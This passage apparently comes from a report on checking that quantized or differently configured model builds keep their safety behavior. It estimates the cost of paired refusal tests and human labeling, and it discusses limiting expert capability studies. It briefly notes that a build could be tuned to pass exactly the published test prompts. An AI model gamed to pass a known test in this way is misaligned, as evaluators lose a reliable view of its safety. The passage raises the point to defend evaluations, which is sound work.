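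A provider with three weight formats and two cache formats on three types of processor has 18 configurations to test. Running a paired refusal test on each, with 426 harmful and 426 harmless prompts, takes about 15,000 replies, a small load for a company that serves a chat model. Human labeling takes more work. At 10% churn, each set of prompts would produce about 43 split pairs. Labeling those and a sample of 140 other pairs from each set would mean roughly 6,600 pairs across all configurations, or about 110 hours at a minute each. The provider could reduce this by running the full test on each new set of weights or cache format and checking only a few refusals when it changes processors.

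Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can cost far more, especially if they involve human experts, and developers already limit their use of expert studies. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, because other Claude models are more capable. Developers could treat quantized builds similarly, running expert studies only on the strongest version and repeating the cheaper tests on the others, with extra checks for any knowledge they had tried to remove.

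A hobbyist who quantizes a model with one command is unlikely to spend even a few hours labeling replies. The original developer could make the test easier by publishing the prompts and the labels for the reference model's replies, so the hobbyist would only have to run the new build and label its replies. Kaya released labels in this form and withheld the replies to harmful prompts. But someone could tune a build to pass on exactly the published prompts, so an independent tester would still need a private set.
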